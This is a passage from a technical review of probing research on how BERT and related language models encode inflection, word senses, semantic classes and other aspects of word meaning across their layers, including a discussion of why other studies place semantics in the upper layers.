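Li and Subramani also probed saved versions of two text-generating models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. Lexeme accuracy was highest in the early versions and tended to decline with further training. This also suggests that lexeme accuracy doesn't measure how much a model knows about word meaning, which should increase with training.

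A stricter test would train a probe to identify lexemes from forms like "walk" and "walks", then test it on "walked", across thousands of lexemes. Success would show that the layer links the forms of a word, not just that the probe can recognize each form separately. It would not show that the layer places "walk" near words with similar meanings, such as "stroll".

A model has to identify a word before it can retrieve the word's meaning. BERT can do this from the start for words that have their own row in its embedding table. But "finalize" is split into subwords, and at layer 0 the last one, "##ize", could just as well belong to "tribalize". Splitting can matter a lot. In Qwen2.5-7B, lexeme accuracy in Russian is only .315 at the bottom but .960 a quarter of the way up, probably because the last fragment of a split Russian word rarely identifies the whole word by itself.

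Li and Subramani also compared whole words with fragments in the embedding layer, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" Whole-word vectors did much better than averages of fragment vectors in every model they tested. This supports the suggestion that split words lower layer 0's scores in the 2020 analogy test.

### Attention outputs and the running vector

To see which part of a layer carries this information, Li and Subramani trained probes on the output of the attention heads and on the running vector. Averaged over models, lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was roughly .2 to .4 on the attention outputs and .6 to .9 on the running vector. Inflection accuracy was .7 to 1.0 across both, and higher on the running vector.

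They take this to mean that attention mainly gathers context, while the running vector preserves information about the word itself. That fits BERT's additive design, but the same design means the comparison cannot show where the information is stored. The study also has no separate results for the feed-forward step's output. According to the appendix, the attention probes used an average over all the heads in a layer, which could have hidden information that individual heads carry.

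### Inflection in languages with more ambiguous forms

English inflection is easy to read in BERT's lowest layers because a word's form usually shows it. This is less true of German, where the article "der" can be nominative, dative or genitive depending on the sentence. *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages* (Edmiston, 2020) compared English, French, German, Russian and Spanish, using a model the size of BERT Base for each. Edmiston used probes to predict features such as number, tense and case, and scored them with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

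Averaged over features, the linear probe's score for English was .93 at the input, .94 at layer 1 and .96 or .97 from layer 2 to the top. French and Spanish also started high, at .95 and .94. German rose from .85 at the input to .96 at layer 6, and Russian from .89 to .96, and both fell slightly by layer 12. In untrained models the scores were much lower and declined with depth, from .68 to .60 in German. The improvement across layers in the trained models therefore depends on what the layers learned and not on depth alone.

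Some of that improvement comes from ambiguous forms. In both German and Russian, probes for the case of ambiguous words did better in the middle layers than in the bottom layers. Edmiston found no such upward trend for German words with only one possible case. Ambiguous forms remained harder overall, so context helped but did not remove all the ambiguity.

In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) extended this work to 247 tasks in 42 languages. They tested multilingual BERT, which has the same 12-layer design but was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. No target word appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing whole words. It could still learn to recognize familiar endings, which are a legitimate clue to inflection.

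A probe on a weighted sum of all of multilingual BERT's layers averaged 90.4% accuracy. The embedding layer alone reached about 80%. The lower layers were also around 10 points behind the weighted sum, and the gap gradually shrank to almost nothing in the upper layers. When the whole model had random weights, accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 41.0% for always choosing the most common label.

Acs and colleagues also hid different parts of each sentence to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer. In multilingual BERT, the target word contributed 58.9% and its context 41.1%. The embedding layer doesn't use context, which helps explain why it performs worse. Only two of the 247 tasks are in English, so the average mostly describes languages with richer inflection.

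In *Morph Call*, Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova (2021) tested four multilingual encoders on 46 tasks in English, French, German and Russian. When a probe had to detect whether a word carried a feature such as number or gender, accuracy leveled off at layers 5 to 8 of the 12-layer models. For case, it peaked at layers 4 and 5 and then held steady. Other tasks required the probe to detect errors such as "It make a huge difference." Mikhailov and colleagues found the information relevant to these errors mainly in layers 5 to 12 in French, German and Russian, but across all layers in English.

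They say this contradicts the common view that lower layers store morphology, the structure of word forms. But their evidence comes from reading hidden states, and the tasks have different requirements. Recognizing that "make" is wrong after "it" depends on the relation between the two words, while recognizing a plural noun may only take its ending. A simple count of word fragments did well on the single-word tasks but was often close to chance on the inflection errors.

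In English, inflection is readable at nearly every layer, both in these studies and in Li and Subramani's. In the other languages, it is easier to read from the middle and upper layers. The lower layers have no special role in inflection in either case, unlike in the 2020 tests of word similarity.

### Whether BERT uses the number it encodes

A property can be readable at every layer without BERT using it, so Li and Subramani also tried changing a word's inflection inside the models. For each inflection category, they averaged the hidden states and subtracted a scaled average of the other categories' hidden states. They added the resulting vector to the hidden states of 1,000 test words. In most models, this changed the predicted category 98% to 100% of the time at nearly every layer.

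However, the prediction came from Li and Subramani's own linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum, so a large enough shift toward one category will nearly always change its prediction, whether or not the model uses that direction. They acknowledge that they measured the effect on the probe, not on the models' output.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) gave BERT sentences with the verb blanked out, such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". BERT needs the number of "boy" to get this right, and the plural "keys" serves as a distraction.

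They then erased number from the hidden states. They first trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural. If its weights form the vector θ, the erasing step replaces a hidden state r with

r′ = r − (θᵀr / ‖θ‖²) θ

This removes the part of r that the probe used. If θ pointed along the first of the 768 values, for example, the step would set that value to zero and leave the other 767 unchanged. Lasri and colleagues then trained a new probe on what remained, erased again, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict grammatical number.

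Erasing number information impaired BERT's choice of verb form, which is strong evidence that the model relies on the linear encoding of number that a probe can read. But BERT uses separate number encodings for nouns and verbs, and a single probe trained on both could still read number almost perfectly. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model uses it and "spurious" if a probe can exploit it but the model does not use it.

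Grammatical number was almost fully readable from nouns and verbs at every layer, so a curve of probe scores would be flat and would not show how number moves between words. Interventions showed that BERT passes number from the noun to the position of its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly indirectly, through other words in the sentence.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, also judged interventions by the model's output, but in text-generating models. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. After a phrase such as "the men in the park", removing the plural features from the noun led the small model Pythia-70M to produce "is" instead of "are". Changing the singular features was less effective, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the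 default. Two larger models gave similar results. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not test BERT, so the finding about layers 3 to 8 still rests on the 2022 study. Like that study, theirs found more readable information about number than affected the output. In Pythia-70M, only some of the features that mark plural nouns affected the verb when altered.

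## Which aspects of word meaning appear early, and which appear late?

Number and tense are fairly simple targets for a probe because each has only a few possible values, but a word's meaning has many more aspects. "Coffin", for example, names something people can touch, has unpleasant associations, and is rarer than "table". *Where meaning lives* covers 58 properties of this kind in ten language models, including BERT Large, and compares the depths at which a probe predicts each one best.

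### From frequency to feeling

The 58 properties come from psychNorms, a collection of word data from dozens of psychological studies. Most are human ratings, such as how pleasant a word is (its valence), how concrete it is, or how strongly people experience what it refers to by touch or smell. Others record how quickly people recognize a word or read it aloud. Another 16 come from text, with ten measuring how often a word occurs and six measuring how varied its contexts are.

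The researchers chose 9,966 English words that had values for as many of the properties as possible. For every property, model and layer, they used ridge regression to train linear probes on random sets of 4,000 words, then tested them on words left out of training. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a probe predicts. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse.

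As a control, they shuffled each property's values among the words and retrained the probe. Selectivity is again the real score minus the control score. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's tests, all the test words were new to the probe, so the control scores were negative, from −.58 to −.01, and subtracting them raises selectivity. For example, a hypothetical real score of .50 and control score of −.10 would give a selectivity of .60. A layer can therefore gain selectivity because its probe does especially badly on shuffled values, which has little to do with meaning.

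The researchers summarized where each property is most readable by computing an average depth, giving more weight to layers whose selectivity was further above the worst layer's. Frequency and other usage properties had the lowest average depths. Valence, concreteness and social meaning came later. The researchers then ranked the properties by depth in each model, using context-averaged vectors. The correlation between any two models' rankings was above .30, and it reached more than .70 between models of the same general design. The agreement remained after they removed the 16 properties that come from text.

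Frequency may appear early because much of it is already reflected in how BERT's tokenizer divides words. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare ones, so the two groups have different vectors at layer 0, before any transformer layer has processed them. Many of the other properties overlap with frequency. People learn common words earlier and recognize them faster, so a probe for age of learning may partly pick up frequency. These related properties tend to appear in this order, but they don't form a series of separate stages.

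The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. For encoders such as BERT, however, part of the top layers' weakness depends on the control. The best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in only 7% of cases when measured by selectivity, but in 30% when measured by plain R².

### How the encoding method changes the answer

The researchers repeated this with isolated words, with words placed in a question about their meaning, and with averages over 50 sentences from the web. Both methods that supplied context gave higher selectivity than isolated words on all 58 properties, with a median gain of .112. Averaging over sentences worked best, and the question came close.

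The encoding method also changed the shape of the curves. Selectivity varied more between layers and peaked later for isolated words, while for words in context it stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak across large parts of the network. These differences were about as large as the differences between models.

Saying that a property "peaks at layer 6" can therefore mean different things. On a flat curve, most other layers reveal the property nearly as well as the best one. On the steeper curve for isolated words, the best layer stands out more, but part of its advantage comes from the unusual input.

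Encoding words in isolation does not always favor the same layers. In the word comparisons by Vulić and colleagues, it hurt the upper layers most, whereas here it moved the peak upward. The two results are compatible because a cosine compares vectors as they are, while a probe learns a separate weighted sum for each property. But no simple correction would convert one kind of result into the other. A claim about where BERT keeps word meaning is much safer if it holds for both isolated and context-averaged vectors. *Where meaning lives* cautions that a lower score shows that the information is less accessible to a linear probe, not that it is missing.

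### How much a word's vectors differ between sentences

Averaging hides how far the hidden states of one word lie from each other. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* measures this with a quantity called self-similarity. For a word that occurs in n sentences, with hidden states h₁ to hₙ at some layer, it is the average cosine over all pairs of occurrences:

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(hⱼ, hₖ)

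If a layer did not use context, every occurrence of a word would have the same vector and self-similarity would be 1. Self-similarity falls as a layer adapts the vector more to the sentence.

Raw cosines are misleading here because the hidden states of all words tend to point in roughly the same direction. Researchers call this crowding into a narrow cone anisotropy. Suppose that a word's self-similarity is .95. If two randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0, then .95 means that context barely affects the word. But if two random words have an average cosine of .99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than unrelated words usually are. The correction is to estimate the average cosine between random word occurrences at the same layer, from a sample of 1,000, and subtract it:

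SelfSim*(w) = SelfSim(w) − Baseline

In BERT Base, the cone generally narrows toward the top, although it is narrower at layer 11 than at layer 12. Self-similarity still falls with depth after correcting for this crowding, so the vectors do become more specific to their sentences. The crowding matters less for the word-similarity scores from 2020, which depend only on the order of the cosines within a layer and would not change if every cosine rose by the same amount.

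Lower self-similarity can reflect more varied contexts rather than better separation of word senses. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values because they occur in very varied sentences, though they have no set of distinct senses comparable to those of "bank". Different words in the same sentence also become less alike in most of BERT's upper layers, but they remain more alike than random words.

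The same study's single-vector summaries of words also did worse in the upper layers on some tests. On the SimLex-999 similarity ratings, they scored .315 at layer 1 and .233 at layer 12, and on one set of analogies their score fell from .389 to .307. But on a test of sorting words into categories such as animals and tools, their score hardly changed (.365 and .360).

Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, urge caution about the finding that context has more influence in deeper layers. In short sentences where the ambiguous word always came second, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", BERT's upper layers separated different uses more strongly, and probes identified senses best in the middle and upper layers. This pattern didn't carry over consistently to longer sentences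 where the word's position varied. The counterevidence is weak, because the probes on the longer sentences either failed or scored about the same at every layer, and the data had few examples of some senses. Still, the results show that sentence length and word position can affect a trend that seems to depend only on depth.

### Word senses

A more direct test is whether a hidden state shows which sense a word has in a sentence. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) first ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word through BERT Base and drew a two-dimensional map of the word's hidden states. For "die", the map had clearly separate clusters for three meanings, including the singular of "dice". Within one cluster, the points were arranged roughly by how many people had died.

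They then measured the effect with a simple classifier. For each sense of a word in SemCor, a collection of texts with hand-labeled senses, they averaged the hidden states of its uses to get a centroid. The classifier assigns a new use of the word the sense with the nearest centroid, or the most common sense if the word was missing from SemCor. This method scored an F1 of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense, and accuracy rose with each layer. The improvement over the baseline is modest, partly because the most common sense is often right.

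The lower layers encode more about word senses than the plain distances between hidden states show. Coenen and colleagues also trained a linear transformation of the hidden states that brought uses of the same sense closer together and moved different senses apart. It added only 0.4 points at the final layer but considerably more at earlier layers.

In another experiment, Coenen and colleagues tested how far neighboring text can pull a word toward the wrong sense. They used "and" to join pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as a man who "went" to London and a man who "went" prone on his stomach. At the final layer, this raised the share of words closer to the wrong sense from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence instead made no difference. Attention evidently mixes in information from the other use of the word, even when it belongs to an unrelated statement.

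Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, repeated the centroid test at each of the 12 layers of several models, using SemCor and example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English. They dropped words with only one sense and senses with fewer than five examples, then built the centroids from 80% of the data and tested on the rest. BERT's accuracy peaked at layer 10 on SemCor and layer 11 on the dictionary sentences, and was slightly lower at layer 12. This largely confirms the 2019 result but corrects the claim that accuracy keeps rising through the last layer.

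BERT scored about 20 points higher on the dictionary sentences than on SemCor. Teglia and colleagues ruled out the number of senses per word as the cause, since it averages just under three in both collections. They also ruled out the imbalance between common and rare senses. The dictionary sentences are probably easier because editors choose examples that make each sense obvious. In DeBERTa-v3, a later encoder, the average cosine similarity at layer 7 was .69 within a sense and .18 between senses for the dictionary sentences, compared with .61 and .48 for SemCor, where the senses lay much closer together. The dictionary scores probably overstate how well BERT separates senses in ordinary text.

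The late peak for word senses does not appear in every model. DeBERTa-v3 did best at layers 7 and 8, and its score on SemCor fell from .711 at those layers to .552 at layer 12. Teglia and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training tasks. BERT learned mainly by guessing blanked-out words, while DeBERTa-v3 learned to spot words that another model had replaced.

### Semantic classes

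*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) used 34 broad classes rather than dictionary senses, because dictionary senses can differ only slightly. "Apple", for example, is an organization in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". The examples came from English Wikipedia, and the probe for each class was a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units.

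Zhao and colleagues probed vectors for single uses of a word and averages of a word's vectors across sentences. The probe had to identify the word's class in one sentence from a single use, and every class the word could have from an average. Because the tasks differ, their absolute scores are only roughly comparable. The table shows both, along with Teglia and colleagues' sense scores for the lowercase version of BERT Base. All values are F1 scores. Zhao and colleagues number the layers from 0, so their layer 0 is layer 1 here.

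| Layer | Class, single use | Class, averaged word | Sense, SemCor | Sense, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | .652 | – | – |
| 1 | .645 | .744 | .467 | .713 |
| 2 | .688 | .756 | .527 | .761 |
| 3 | .708 | .762 | .599 | .784 |
| 4 | .737 | .773 | .630 | .805 |
| 5 | .766 | .783 | .658 | .828 |
| 6 | .777 | .788 | .675 | .836 |
| 7 | .790 | .790 | .680 | .843 |
| 8 | .810 | .802 | .686 | .857 |
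| 9 | .824 | .806 | .688 | .868 |
| 10 | .828 | **.809** | **.692** | .883 |
| 11 | .830 | .808 | .691 | **.887** |
| 12 | **.831** | .806 | .679 | .886 |

The scores for single uses are highest at the top, but most of the improvement happens in lower layers. The largest step is from layer 1 to layer 2, and about 65% of the total rise is complete by layer 5. For word senses, 85% of the rise on SemCor and 66% of the rise on the dictionary sentences is complete by layer 5. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that context has its strongest effect in the lower layers and that the top two add very little. This is compatible with the claim that meaning in context is found in the upper layers, because that claim is about the score at each layer rather than the gain from one layer to the next.

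At layer 1, BERT has only begun to process word meaning. A crude alternative, averaging the layer 0 vectors for all the subwords in the sentence, scored .670 on single uses, which was higher than layer 1 but lower than layer 2. By layer 12, BERT scored 16 points higher than this average.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how many neighboring words BERT could see. A few words on each side gave most of the benefit. In a sentence about what the Azande speak, for example, two words on either side were enough for the probe to tell that "Zande" meant the language and not the people. With no neighboring words, all layers did about equally badly. This hints that the layers don't add much stored knowledge about these words, since that knowledge might have raised scores with depth even without a sentence. But it is weak evidence, because a lone word is an unusual input for BERT.

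The tokenizer causes some of the remaining errors by splitting words into fragments. For example, it splits "glutamate" into "g", "##lu", "##tama" and "##te". The probe failed to recognize "glutamate" as a biological term in a sentence about brain development where many other words were also split.

The averaged-word column is a problem for a simple version of the claim about lower layers. An averaged vector represents a word in general, yet its score rises until almost the top layer and barely drops afterwards. In the similarity tests of Vulić and colleagues, by contrast, averaged vectors peaked at layer 1 in English and then got worse.

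Several differences could explain the conflict. As in relation prediction, a neural network may detect information that cosine similarity misses. The classes are also very broad, and places, people and organizations make up about 62% of the word and class pairs in the test data. The sentences containing a rare surname provide much of the evidence that it belongs to a person, and the average collects this evidence. The result shows that the upper layers of BERT retain broad facts about a word in a usable form. It provides less evidence about finer relations between ordinary words, such as the closeness of "rug" and "carpet".

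### Spelling, word form and meaning

At layer 0, a word's vector combines all its senses. Zhao and colleagues found that the entries closest to "suit" in BERT's embedding table include "suited", "lawsuit" and "slacks", which reflect the verb, the court case and the garment. Several of the neighbors also share letters with "suit".

To find out how much of the similarity between uses comes from the word itself and how much from its meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared four kinds of sentence pairs. A pair could contain the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, two synonyms, or two unrelated words. They worked with the 3,072 numbers inside each feed-forward step, not with the hidden states. From the average similarities S, they computed

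R = (S(same word, different sense) − S(synonyms)) / (S(same word, same sense) − S(unrelated words))

A positive R means that sharing a word form makes two uses more alike than sharing a meaning does. With invented similarities of .90 for the same word in the same sense, .70 for the same word in different senses, .50 for synonyms and .40 for unrelated words, R would be .20 / .50 = .40.

For BERT Base, R was .778 in the embedding table, .662 in the first layer, .398 in the fifth and .225 in the tenth. It then rose to .360 in the eleventh and fell to .209 in the twelfth. The influence of word form therefore shrinks by about two thirds from the first layer to the last, but even in the twelfth layer, "bank" in a sentence about loans resembles "bank" in a sentence about rivers more than one synonym resembles another.

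The ratio R falls if different senses of a word move apart or if synonyms move together, so it can't show which similarity has changed. The table of sense scores suggests that senses moving apart is at least part of the explanation. Only a small share of the 3,072 individual numbers seems to distinguish senses. In every layer of BERT, fewer than 1% of them differed strongly between two senses of a word, and this share was nearly as high in the first layer (.63%) as in the last (.79%).

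All these tests start from categories that the researchers chose in advance. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, instead clustered the hidden states first and then compared the clusters with known categories. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles, leaving out very frequent words, and sorted them into 1,000 clusters at each layer by the distances between their vectors. They counted a cluster as a match for a category if at least 90% of the cluster's members belonged to that category.

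At layer 0, clusters most often consisted of words that shared a string of letters, and these became steadily rarer in higher layers. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, since two words with a common fragment share part of their averaged vector even if they are otherwise unrelated. Clusters based on suffixes such as "-ful" were most frequent in the lower-middle layers. A suffix often carries grammatical information, unlike an arbitrary string such as "ome".

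Two of the reference lists, WordNet and LIWC, group words by meaning without regard to the sentence. WordNet is a database that organizes words by sense, and LIWC sorts them by psychological theme. Both matched the clusters best at layer 0 and in the lower layers, and the match weakened steadily after the middle layers. Some lower-layer clusters contained words for family relations or for directions in space. Parts of speech and other labels that depend on the sentence matched best in the middle and upper layers.

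This is the clearest support in these studies for the view that general word meaning belongs to the lower layers. But few clusters matched a meaning category. At layer 12, 39 of the 1,000 clusters matched WordNet and 15 matched LIWC, compared with 297 for parts of speech. The curves by layer also show each category relative to its own maximum, so a high point for WordNet at layer 0 doesn't mean that most clusters there contained words with a shared meaning.

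The upper layers also group words by meaning, despite the poor matches there. Three people examined 279 clusters from layer 12 and found 243 of them meaningful. Of the 174 labels they used, 152 described a shared meaning. One cluster contained places in Germany. Two others separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, which only context can distinguish. A list of words with fixed categories can't capture these groupings.

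### How general meaning can fade from view

A simple model shows how a layer could keep a word's general meaning and still do worse on tests of it. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of two parts:

h = w + c

The part w is the same for every use of the word, while c depends on the sentence. Assume also that c is unrelated to w and varies randomly between sentences. If w has a squared length of 4 and c a squared length of 1, the cosine between two uses of the word is 4 / (4 + 1) = .80. If a higher layer increases the squared length of c to 4, the cosine drops to 4 / (4 + 4) = .50, so self-similarity falls even though w is unchanged.

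The same effect lowers the measured similarity between different words. If the w parts of "horse" and "pony" have a cosine of .75, their dot product is 3, and two single uses have a cosine of 3 / 5 = .60 at the lower layer and 3 / 8 = .375 at the higher one. The cosine falls because the sentence-specific parts are larger, even though the w parts are as similar as before. A probe can learn to ignore c if c lies in different directions from w. This is consistent with the finding by Coenen and colleagues that a trained transformation needed only 128 dimensions to match the accuracy of all 768 on word senses.

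Averaging should also recover the general meaning. Over 100 sentences, the random parts largely cancel, so the squared length of c in the average shrinks from 4 to .04. The cosine between "horse" and "pony" returns to 3 / 4.04, or about .74. This model would predict both the flat curves for context-averaged vectors in *Where meaning lives* and the high scores for averaged words in the upper layers.

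This can't be the whole explanation, because the English similarity scores from 2020 fell toward the top layers even with averages over 100 sentences. Real sentence-specific parts aren't random, and averaging over them blurs a word's different uses, as Chronis and Erk argued. The upper layers may also change w itself, for example by encoding relatedness more strongly than similarity. Any of these effects could lower the similarity scores, so the drop doesn't show that the upper layers have lost what the lower layers encode about a word.

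## Why do other studies place semantics in the upper layers?

People often describe BERT as encoding surface features, such as sentence length, in its lower layers, syntax in its middle layers and semantics in its upper layers. This seems to contradict the finding that the lower layers give the best vectors for comparing words. The description comes mainly from two 2019 studies, and most of what they counted as semantics was not the meaning of single words.

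### What the semantic tasks asked

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained probes for ten sentence properties at every layer of BERT Base. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Category | What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Best | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 (3) | 69.5 |
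| Surface | Which words the sentence contains | 24.9 | 69.8 (4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 35.9 | 41.3 (6) | 34.7 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of main phrases | 63.6 | 84.1 (7) | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | Whether the word order is intact | 50.3 | 87.0 (9) | 86.4 |
| Semantic | Tense of the main clause | 82.2 | 90.0 (9) | 89.5 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 77.6 | 88.1 (6) | 84.0 |
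| Semantic | Number of the object | 76.7 | 82.2 (7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 49.9 | 65.2 (12) | 65.2 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 53.9 | 78.7 (9) | 74.9 |

Three of the five semantic tasks test inflection (tense and number). The replaced-word task comes closest to word meaning, but it tests whether a word fits its sentence rather than what the word means.

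The semantic tasks don't peak much later than the syntactic ones. The syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks all peak at layers 6, 7 or 9. Only the replaced-word task peaks higher, and its best score is just 15 points above chance. Jawahar and colleagues also clustered phrases by their vectors and compared the clusters with grammatical types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match was best at layer 1 and got steadily worse up to layer 8, so at least one kind of syntactic information is easiest to find in the lowest layer.

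The choice of vector also matters. For the ten tasks, Jawahar and colleagues used only the hidden state of the special marker at the start of the sentence. At layer 0, this marker has the same vector in every sentence, and information about the words can reach it only through attention. This probably explains why the probe for word content scores only 24.9% at layer 1, even though the words are easy to identify from their own hidden states there. The score peaks at layer 4. In a BERT with random weights, it stays below 1%, so the information about which words occur in the marker's hidden state depends almost entirely on training.

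### Two measures of depth

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT's layers with a traditional language-processing pipeline. In such a pipeline, one program tags parts of speech, the next parses the sentence, and later ones work out who did what to whom and which phrases refer to the same thing.

Their method, edge probing, turns every task into labeling one or two stretches of text. The probe receives the hidden states of those stretches only, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from BERT. Three of their eight tasks label a single stretch:

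- the part of speech of a word
- the grammatical type of a phrase
- the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organization

The other five label a pair:

- the grammatical dependency between two words
- the semantic role of a phrase, such as "Anna" as the seller in "Anna sold the car"
- coreference, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- semantic proto-roles, which are properties such as whether a participant acts deliberately
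- the relation between two nouns, such as an object and its destination

Entity labeling comes closest to testing the meaning of a word or name. Most of the tasks usually counted as semantic are about relations.

Tenney and colleagues measured depth in two ways. In the first, the probe works on a weighted sum of a subword's hidden states from all layers:

h = γ · Σ sₗ hₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, and γ is an overall scaling factor. The weights sₗ are positive and add up to one, and the probe learns them along with its task. The center of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

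Center of gravity = Σ l · sₗ

For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first probe has only layer 0, the next has layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. The gain from a layer is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to it, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

Gainₗ = Scoreₗ − Scoreₗ₋₁

Expected layer = Σ l · Gainₗ / Σ Gainₗ

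The sums in the second measure start at layer 1, so they leave out everything that the probe already gets right at layer 0.

The two measures can give different answers for the same task. Here are invented results for a model with four layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with all layers up to this one | 80 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 92 |
| Gain | – | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight when all layers are available | .05 | .10 | .15 | .40 | .30 |

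The expected layer is (8 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 12, or about 1.6, while the center of gravity is 2.8. Most of the examples that can't be solved at layer 0 become solvable at layer 1. But layer 3 keeps most of the information in layer 1 and adds what the harder examples need, so a probe with access to every layer gives layer 3 the most weight. Neither number reflects the 80 points already available at layer 0.

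Tenney and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in the 24-layer BERT Large. For many tasks, the gains were highest in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But a probe already labeled 89% of parts of speech correctly at layer 0. The early expected layer for this task therefore describes only the minority of words that need context, such as those that can be either a noun or a verb. A test of general word meaning would have the same problem, because the embedding layer already provides much of the answer and the expected layer does not reflect that.

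For proto-roles and relations between nouns, the learned weights were close to equal across all layers. Equal weights for layers 0 to 24 put the center of gravity at 12. That value means that no layer stands out, though it could be mistaken for evidence for the middle layers. Tenney and colleagues concluded that semantic information is generally spread across the whole network, while syntactic information is easier to locate. In popular summaries, this is simplified to the claim that semantics is in the top layers.

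### How examples and labels change the order

Tasks differ in how much text an example spans, and longer spans tend to need more layers. In Jawahar and colleagues' tests of subject–verb agreement, a probe had to predict whether a blanked-out verb was singular or plural. With no misleading nouns between subject and verb, it scored 95.0% at layer 5, close to its best score of 95.7% at layer 8. With four nouns of the opposite number in between, the grammatical rule was the same, but the probe scored only 36.1% at layer 5 and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9.

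Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, examined this effect in BERT Base for every edge-probing task except parts of speech. They grouped the test examples by length and computed the expected layer for each range. Within every range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when they compared dependencies spanning nine or more tokens with entities spanning three to five, the order reversed.

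Slobodkin and colleagues could put the seven tasks in 196 of the 5,040 possible orders by varying the mix of lengths separately for each task. A ranking of tasks by layer therefore depends partly on which sentences are in the test data. This matters for single words, which have the shortest possible spans. When a word-level property appears in a lower layer than coreference, the difference may come from distance as well as from the kind of information.

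The labels can matter as much as the examples. Linguists have several systems for naming semantic roles, and *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three of them on the same texts, using multilingual BERT. PropBank, the system Tenney and colleagues used, has a few numbered roles and follows syntax closely. VerbNet has broader roles such as "Agent" and groups verbs that behave alike. FrameNet has specific roles such as "Buyer", which depend on the kind of situation the verb describes.

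Kuznetsov and Gurevych let the probe learn separate layer weights for the verb and for the phrase whose role it had to name. Under all three labeling systems, the weights for the phrase were concentrated in much the same layers as those for dependencies. For the verb, the probe also relied on these layers with English PropBank labels, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels it relied more on the lower layers, where probes could best identify the word itself. The same was true with German PropBank labels, which annotators had derived from FrameNet labels.

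Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that the lower layers implicitly encode information about verb senses. If so, "semantics" can appear in the lower layers when the labels depend on the meaning of a word. But word identity could explain the result almost as well. To choose the label "Buyer", a probe may only need to recognize the verb "buy" and learn which roles go with it.

A single layer number can also hide differences within one task. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) tested multilingual BERT and BERTje, a Dutch model with BERT's design. The tasks appeared in roughly the same order as in English, and the learned weights peaked at layers 5 to 9, somewhat earlier in the multilingual model.

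They then looked more closely at parts of speech. For 85% of the test words, the probes were right at every layer of both models. Among the remaining 1,720 words, the pattern across layers depended on the part of speech. Scores for function words such as pronouns and determiners mostly rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Nouns reached their best scores early, and verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognize in the later layers.

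In one case, the BERTje probes correctly labeled the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") in the lowest layers, labeled it a proper noun at several layers from 4 to 9, and then labeled it correctly again. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the model may group the word by meaning in those middle layers, since it resembles a name. They recommend combining layers instead of relying on the best one, which the results for word vectors also suggest.

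### Other measures and other models

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) describe another weakness of learned weights. If one layer's vectors are much shorter than those of other layers, the probe may give that layer a large weight just to compensate for their length. This happens at layer 0 of XLNet, a model related to BERT that learned to predict words in shuffled order. BERT's vectors have similar lengths at all layers, so the problem is less serious for Tenney and colleagues' results than for comparisons between models.

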